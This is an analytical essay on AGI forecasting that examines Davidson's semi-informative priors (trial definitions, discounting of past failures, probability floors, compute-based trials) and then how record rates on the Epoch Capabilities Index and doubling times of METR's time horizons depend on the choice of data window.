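Exponential forgetting would handle these precedents badly. With a half-life of 100 years, the industrial revolution would keep about 18% of its weight and the agricultural revolution almost none, and the estimated rate would be about 1 in 800 a year. Davidson's weighting keeps both events at full weight and changes only how many trials it took to produce them. This is better if ancient years saw few revolutions because little research was happening, since the revolutions that did happen are still evidence of what a given amount of progress can produce.

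### Counting effort instead of years

The same idea can be applied within AI's own history, where a year of work in 2020 involved far more researchers than a year in 1960. Davidson's preferred trial in this case is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. He derives it from a standard economic model of research:

yearly increase in technology = δ × researchers × (current level of technology)^φ

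Here δ is a constant, and φ describes how past progress affects new research. Steady progress has usually required ever more researchers, which suggests that φ is below 1. In that case the level of technology is proportional to total researcher-years raised to the power 1/(1−φ). If φ is 0.5, for example, a 1% increase in total research raises the level of technology by about 2%. Davidson assumes that each 1% improvement in AI technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so the chance is also constant for each 1% increase in total research.

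He chooses the first-trial probability so that, if AI research had grown at a typical rate, the new definition would give the same forecasts as calendar years. He takes the typical rate to be 4.3% a year, the growth rate of American research as a whole between 1930 and 2014. But the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so each year contained about two and a half times as many trials as it would in a typical field. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 per calendar year, this raises the forecast for 2036 from 8.9% to 13%.

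Re-counting applies to past and future years alike, so the 64 years of failure become about 159 failed trials and the 16 years ahead become about 40 new ones. A forecaster who re-counted only the years ahead would get 20%, because they would include the extra researchers' future chances to succeed but not their past failures.

Davidson also considered counting every researcher-year equally. If the number of researchers grows by 11% a year, each new year adds about 11% to the total number of trials so far, and the chance of AGI settles at roughly 10% a year. He rejected this definition of a trial partly because that chance would stay the same even after a million years of failure.

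### Forgetting failures creates a floor

Exponential forgetting has the same problem. Under Laplace's rule, 64 failures reduce the annual chance of AGI to 1/66, or 1.5%. With λ = 0.95, those failures count as only 19.3, and the chance is 1/21.3, or 4.7%. The discounted total can never exceed 20, so the chance can never fall below 1/22, or about 4.5%. The forecast chance of AGI by 2036 would be 53%, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule without forgetting.

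That floor exists only if the forecaster keeps the prior at full strength. If they discount Laplace's two imaginary cases along with the real ones, the single imaginary success loses weight too, and there are no real successes to replace it. The yearly chance after 64 failures is then 0.19%, about 1/24 of what it would be with the full prior, and it keeps falling towards zero.

Reducing the first-trial probability lowers the floor and weakens the immediate effect of forgetting. The table sets this probability at 1/100 and shows the yearly chance of AGI if the failures continue.

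| Method | 2021 | After another 100 years of failure | After another 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years, no forgetting | 0.61% | 0.38% | 0.09% |
| Re-counted by research, growing at 11% | 0.95% | 0.49% | 0.09% |
| λ = 0.95, prior kept | 0.84% | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| λ = 0.95, prior also discounted | 0.16% | 0.001% | Almost zero |

For the period up to 2036, re-counting by research and forgetting with the prior kept both give about 13%. The reasons are different, though. Re-counting adds more attempts, while forgetting removes old failures. With λ = 0.95, forgetting is also much like moving the regime start time to about 2000, except that the start date keeps advancing and is always about 20 years ago. (The re-counted figure after 1,000 years is generous, because the number of researchers couldn't keep growing by 11% a year for that long.)

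A permanent floor would make sense if researchers regularly switched to completely new approaches, each with its own unknown chance of success, because failures from an abandoned approach would be weak evidence about the current one. But after fifty approaches had failed, a sensible forecaster would start to doubt the fifty-first. Some of what makes AGI hard may be permanent, and old failures are still evidence about that part. Davidson argues on similar grounds that the chance of success in the 501st year of sustained effort, after 500 years of failure, should be lower than in the 51st year, after 50.

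The 4.5% floor from Laplace's rule is hard to defend even today. If the chance of AGI had been 4.5% every year since 1956, there would have been only a 5% chance of reaching the end of 2020 without it. The floor is that high mainly because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% probability of success. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the floor is 0.83%, which is a reasonable approximation for a decade or two but not for centuries.

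A forecaster who wants to discount old failures can avoid a permanent floor on the yearly chance of AGI by keeping a separate hypothesis that AGI is impossible, and never discounting the evidence for it. If they give this hypothesis 20% in 1956 and give the other 80% to the forgetting rule with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the weight on impossibility rises to 31% by the end of 2020. After another 500 years without AGI, it would be 97%, and the overall chance of AGI would be about 0.03% a year.

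Davidson does something similar without discounting older years. Starting with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible lowers his forecast from 8.9% to 6.3%. The drop is much larger for someone who started with a first-trial probability of 1/10, from 18% to 5.9%, because they expected AGI long ago and must now conclude that it is probably impossible. With the 20% included, raising the first-trial probability beyond a certain point therefore lowers today's forecast.

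### Does every trial have the same chance?

The most common objection to the report is that inventions don't have a constant chance of success. Early attempts usually have no chance, because essential tools and knowledge don't exist yet. One critic pointed out that inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on electric lighting for centuries without success, while by the late nineteenth century many people were making light bulbs that worked to some extent. Another commenter replied that Thomas Edison found a good filament by testing thousands of materials, which resembles buying a series of lottery tickets. Both could be right, since a roughly constant chance is plausible for Edison's search but not for the whole period since ancient Greece.

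Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic and gives three replies. The first is that a forecaster can start counting later. If AI research had no chance of success in its first ten years, for example, the count can begin in 1966. He admits that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the chance of success would rise gradually rather than jump in one year.

His second reply is a model in which AGI requires several separate achievements. The chance of having all of them is the product of their individual chances, so it starts very low and rises for decades. To compare this with the simple model, he keeps the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at 25%. The forecast for 2036 is 4.2% with one requirement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Requiring a fixed order delays success further, but after about 50 years the yearly chance is again within a factor of two of the simple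 model's.

The results are this close because Davidson assumes nothing about how many requirements researchers have already met, so in his model there may be only one left. Someone who knew that three independent requirements remained, and gave each the 20% chance of being met by 2036 that Laplace's rule gives, would forecast 0.8%. Good evidence that researchers had met nearly all the requirements would justify a much higher forecast than Davidson's.

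The third reply is that the forecaster can ignore individual trials and treat the method as a way of spreading probability over the total effort AGI might need. Davidson expects that, if the forecaster's opinion about AGI's difficulty stayed the same, other reasonable ways of spreading it would change the forecast by less than a factor of two. He doesn't consider his argument for this conclusive, and the argument depends on the forecaster having no particular reason to expect AGI in one period rather than another.

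Critics also object that there is no clear first trial. Choosing the first-trial probability to match the chance of success over a longer period, such as 20 or 100 years, addresses the arbitrary length of a trial but doesn't determine when to start counting. But with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast for 2036 varies only from 4.1% to 4.8% for start dates between 1945 and 2000, so the objection matters little in practice unless the forecaster starts with a higher first-trial probability.

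A reviewer of the report was more worried about events that would change the chance of success, such as a breakthrough, a government hostile to AI research or a war over the technology. The reviewer also doubted that one probability could express so much uncertainty, and preferred a set of forecasts with a level of confidence in each. Davidson replied that his results are one perspective and not a complete analysis. Breakthroughs are a particular problem for re-counting because it can adjust for the amount of effort but assumes that equal percentage increases in effort always have the same chance of success.

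### What the next five years added

Davidson calculated in advance that if AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. No system had met his definition of AGI by that date. Most of the fall comes from the shorter time remaining rather than from learning from failure. Having 11 years left instead of 16 would by itself reduce 8.0% to about 5.5%.

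Counting trials by computing power gives a different result. Davidson defines one trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. He started the count at the amount of computation one dollar could buy in 1956 and ended it with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 3×10²³ operations. This gives roughly 4,100 trials in 64 years.

He assumed that computing would become 100 times cheaper by 2036. The most expensive training run would cost $100 million in his conservative scenario and $100 billion in his aggressive one. On these assumptions, the runs would use about 6.5×10²⁶ and 6.5×10²⁹ operations, equivalent to about 770 and 1,470 further trials.

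Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5×10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025. That is about 1,700 times as many as for GPT-3, an increase that counts as roughly 750 of Davidson's trials in five years. The largest training run had therefore grown almost as much as in his conservative scenario for sixteen years, and about half as much as in his aggressive one.

How much these extra failures should lower a forecast depends on the first-trial probability for computing power. Davidson bases it on the relative importance of research and computation. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings, while total AI research roughly doubled. He therefore treats one doubling of research as equal to about five doublings of computing power. Combined with his best guess of 1 in 300 per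 calendar year, this implies a first-trial probability of about 1 in 6,300 for compute trials.

After the 4,100 failures up to GPT-3, the chance per trial was about 1 in 10,400. Another 750 failures reduce it to about 1 in 11,200, a fall of only 7%. Meanwhile the number of trials per year has more than doubled, from an average of 64 before 2021 to about 150. If that pace continued, the chance of AGI would be about 1.3% a year. Counting calendar years instead of trials, from the same starting opinion, gives less than 0.3% a year.

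The regime start time also matters more when trials are measured in computing power than in calendar years. Davidson compares two rules based on biology. The brain rule starts in 1956 and gives AGI an even chance by 10²⁴ operations, his estimate of the computation in a human brain from birth to age 30. The evolution rule gives it an even chance by 10⁴¹, an estimate for the whole evolution of animal nervous systems, but counts no failures below 10²¹ operations, enough to run a brain-sized program for about two weeks. In the conservative scenario, the evolution rule gives a 13% chance of AGI by 2036 and the brain rule gives 8.9%. The evolution rule gives the higher forecast, even though it implies AGI will probably need far more computation, because it excludes nearly all the failures before 2020.

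For a forecaster who starts at 1/300, the treatment of ancient years now matters little. Adding weighted failures from 5000 BC onward lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to about 3%, while switching from calendar years to computing power raises the current yearly chance almost fivefold.

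## How much of AI's recent record should set a forecast?

The record for AGI contains only failures, but some other events in AI happen often enough to have a measurable base rate. Their records are only a few years long, so a forecaster who discounts steeply can be left with a handful of cases.

### How often does a new record come?

One such event is a new high score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one score. Epoch AI chose an arbitrary scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

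According to Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026, a new model beat every earlier score in 17 of the 41 months after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, and Epoch gave it a score of 167, well above the previous best of 162.5. That brings the count to 18 record months out of 42.

| Cases used | Chance of a record in a month | Typical error from luck | If a record must win by at least one point |
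|---|---|---|---|
| All 42 months | 43% | 8 points | 33% |
| 12-month half-life | 53% | 9 points | 41% |
| Last 12 months | 67% | 14 points | 50% |

The three estimates differ mostly because of GPT-4. It led the index for 352 days, and Epoch AI finds that no later model has led for even 100. The data therefore begin with ten months without a new high. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead in February 2024, and models have set new highs in 17 of the 31 months since then, or 55%. This count excludes February because that month defined the starting point. The rate was 47% in the first 19 of those months and 67% in the last 12, but the difference is only about 1.1 standard errors, so luck could easily explain it.

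Scoring past forecasts gives a similar answer. Suppose a forecaster had predicted each month from April 2024 to September 2026 using only the months before it. The log score would have been −26.5 with the full record, −24.8 with a 12-month half-life and −24.7 with a 12-month window. Both kinds of discounting gave the actual sequence about six times the probability that the full record gave it, but their scores are too close to show which kind is better. A constant forecast of 50% would have beaten all three with a score of −20.8, mostly because GPT-4's long lead skewed the other forecasts during 2024. An estimate of 50% to 55% fits this record better than 43% or 67%.

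The definition of a record matters about as much as the discount. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.3 points, and four of the 18 record months depend on margins below one point. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores when it adds new data. Earlier in the summer, it put Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, below GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3, and on those figures June 2026 wouldn't count as a record month.

At least one more record has followed. Globaia, a site that charts AI trends, now lists the best score as 174. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it beat GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on many benchmarks. If November was a record month and October wasn't, seven of the last 12 months had records (58%). If both were record months, the count is eight (67%). Over the whole period,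 the share would be 43% or 45%.

None of these rates measures how fast AI is improving. A company that spreads one large improvement over three launches can set three records with it, so more frequent releases can raise the rate even when progress is no faster.

### How fast are time horizons growing?

Forecasters who care about the speed of progress usually fit a trend instead. The most widely used one comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. It introduced its measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it roughly as follows:

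1. Collect tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, that range from seconds to many hours of work.
2. Time skilled people on them, or estimate how long they would take.
3. Run the model on each task and record whether it succeeds.
4. Fit a curve for the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time, and find where it crosses 50%.

Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has a horizon of 320 minutes, which means it completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long, though it may finish them much faster.

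Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a natural way to summarize their growth is by doubling time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) re-estimated the doubling time with a larger set of tasks. The table gives the doubling times, with 95% intervals where METR reports them, and uses the new ones to forecast when a model will reach a horizon of 167 hours, a working month. The forecast starts from 12 hours, about the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026), so reaching 167 hours takes log₂(167/12), or about 3.8, doublings.

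| Models counted | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Time from 12 to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196.5 days | 750 days | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) | 500 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 88.6 days | 340 days | January 2027 |

The choice of window moves the forecast date by 13 months. Over a year, the slowest trend multiplies horizons by 3.6 and the fastest by 17, so the gap between forecasts widens quickly at longer range.

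The forecast also depends on the required reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that horizons were about a fifth as long when a model had to succeed 80% of the time. Reaching that reliability on month-long tasks would therefore take another 2.3 doublings, or 300 days at the middle pace.

### What a shorter window costs

A shorter window makes a trend harder to estimate because it contains fewer models and they cover less time, so each model's distance from the trend tilts the fitted line more. If models arrive steadily and scatter randomly around a straight line, the error in the estimated slope is proportional to 1/L^(3/2), where L is the length of the window, so halving the window multiplies the error by about 2.8.

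METR's intervals widen less than that. On the old tasks, the interval for the pace of growth is about 0.6 doublings a year wide for the window from 2019 and 1.1 for the window from 2023. The difference is modest because dropping those four years removes only three of the models behind the newer trend line: GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. With so few early cases, the 196-day figure depends heavily on those three models. METR gives no interval for the window from 2024.

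A doubling time estimated over a short window is very sensitive to uncertainty about a single model. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Measured from the first GPT-4, 32 months earlier, that range implies a doubling time of 128 to 176 days. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nine months earlier, it implies one of 76 to 182 days, even if the earlier model's horizon is known exactly.

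Changing the tasks also affected estimates from short windows most. When METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, while the estimate since 2019 hardly changed, although METR had to keep the old horizon estimates for the three earliest models.

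The intervals cover chance variation in the choice of tasks and in the model's runs, but not the possibility that the trend has changed. That possibility matters more here, since 196.5 and 88.6 days both lie outside the interval for the window from 2023. The original paper noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but with the shortest tasks left out, growth from 2023 to 2025 still matched growth from 2019 to 2025 to within 11%. Less than a year later, with newer models and different tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was a third shorter than the one since 2019.

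### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in its own index, using scores up to December 2025. It found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024, going from about 8 points a year to about 15. It also found that growth in METR's time horizons had sped up by 40% in October 2024.

The earlier rate is the less certain of the two. Epoch estimated it by extending the index back to December 2021, and warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. GPT-3.5, released in March 2022, has a score of 118.6, with an interval from 104 to 122. Between that model and the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024, the best score rose by about 4 points a year. If GPT-3.5's true score were 104, the rise would have been 11 points a year, and much of the speed-up would disappear.

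Epoch AI's later report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the idea on data from 2022 or 2023 onwards. It compared eight curves, including a straight line, a line with one bend, an exponential and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch scored each curve on how well it predicted the next six months from earlier data alone, much as a forecaster would choose a discount factor. It then removed observations to see whether the ranking changed.

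On three of four measures, two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024.) The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch declined to give a precise growth rate.

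The fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It allows five attempts and no outside tools, which is unlike the conditions companies have recently trained for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected. The three measures that did speed up are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so they are poor evidence about tasks such as negotiating a contract or managing staff.

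The faster trend has held up since. In the September table, the best score in December 2025 was 155.1. At 15 points a year, the best score would have reached 166 by early September 2026, and at 8 points a year it would have reached 161. GPT-6 Astra scored 167.

Epoch's latest trend line, fitted to reasoning models up to June 2026, rises by 14 points a year. The trend looked too fast before Astra's release, because July and August brought no record and the best score fell almost three points behind the line. For the release date, the line predicted 165.3, with a 90% range from 162.0 to 170.8. In November the trend may have been too slow, because the line stood at about 168 and Globaia's 174 is at the very top of the 90% range. But Globaia also lists GPT-4 at 122, while Epoch's September table has 126, so the two sets of scores may not be comparable.

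### Is the fastest trend the right one?

The best argument for a short window is that the change has a plausible cause outside the data. Companies began to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and to use more computing power to answer each question. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were built differently, so their rate of improvement may be a poor guide to the current one.

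Later estimates also favour a faster pace than seven months. Globaia gives a doubling time of four months. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), put it at 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. But four months is about 122 days, which is much closer to the estimate since 2023 than to the 88.6 days since 2024. Epoch's index points the same way. When Epoch launched it, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 130 days. (These estimates share many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.)

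The window starting in 2024 may overstate the pace because it includes the jump when reasoning models arrived. On Epoch's index, the line for reasoning models began about 4.7 points above the line for other models, or nearly one doubling by the five-point rule. Fitting a straight line across a jump counts the jump as steady growth. If horizons were doubling every 122 days and made one extra jump of that size in September 2024, a line fitted from January 2024 to November 2025 would give a doubling time of about 99 days. A forecaster who extended that line would be assuming another such jump about every 16 months.

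The 2024 start date is also suspect because people chose it after seeing the faster results. Like any break date found by searching, it exaggerates the change. Epoch's own break dates don't agree very well. The break in its index came in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and the break in METR's series came a month after them.

Part of the speed-up could also be temporary. Suppose a company raises reinforcement learning's share of its computing budget from 1% to 50%. That is a fifty-fold increase, but the share can only double once more. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can't grow faster than the whole budget. Nobody outside the companies knows how far along they are.

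AI could speed up its own development. According to Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, METR found in November that Anthropic's internal models had roughly doubled the company's pace of progress, though the estimate is very uncertain. If it is right and the effect is recent, even the last two years of data understate the current speed. But this is a single estimate for one company, and the trends already include any speed-up that has reached released models.

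On balance, the window starting in 2023 is the most defensible single choice because it leaves out the three oldest models, has a published interval and roughly matches the later estimates. Averaging over several windows is safer. Weights of 50% on the window starting in 2023, 30% on the one starting in 2024 and 20% on the one starting in 2019 give about 500 days for the step from 12 to 167 hours. These weights are a judgement, so the forecaster should also report the range from January 2027 to February 2028.

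METR's current tests couldn't show whether that forecast came true. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and a working month is ten times as long. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those. It estimated the times for the rest, and errors in those estimates would shift the horizons of the models that determine the recent trend.
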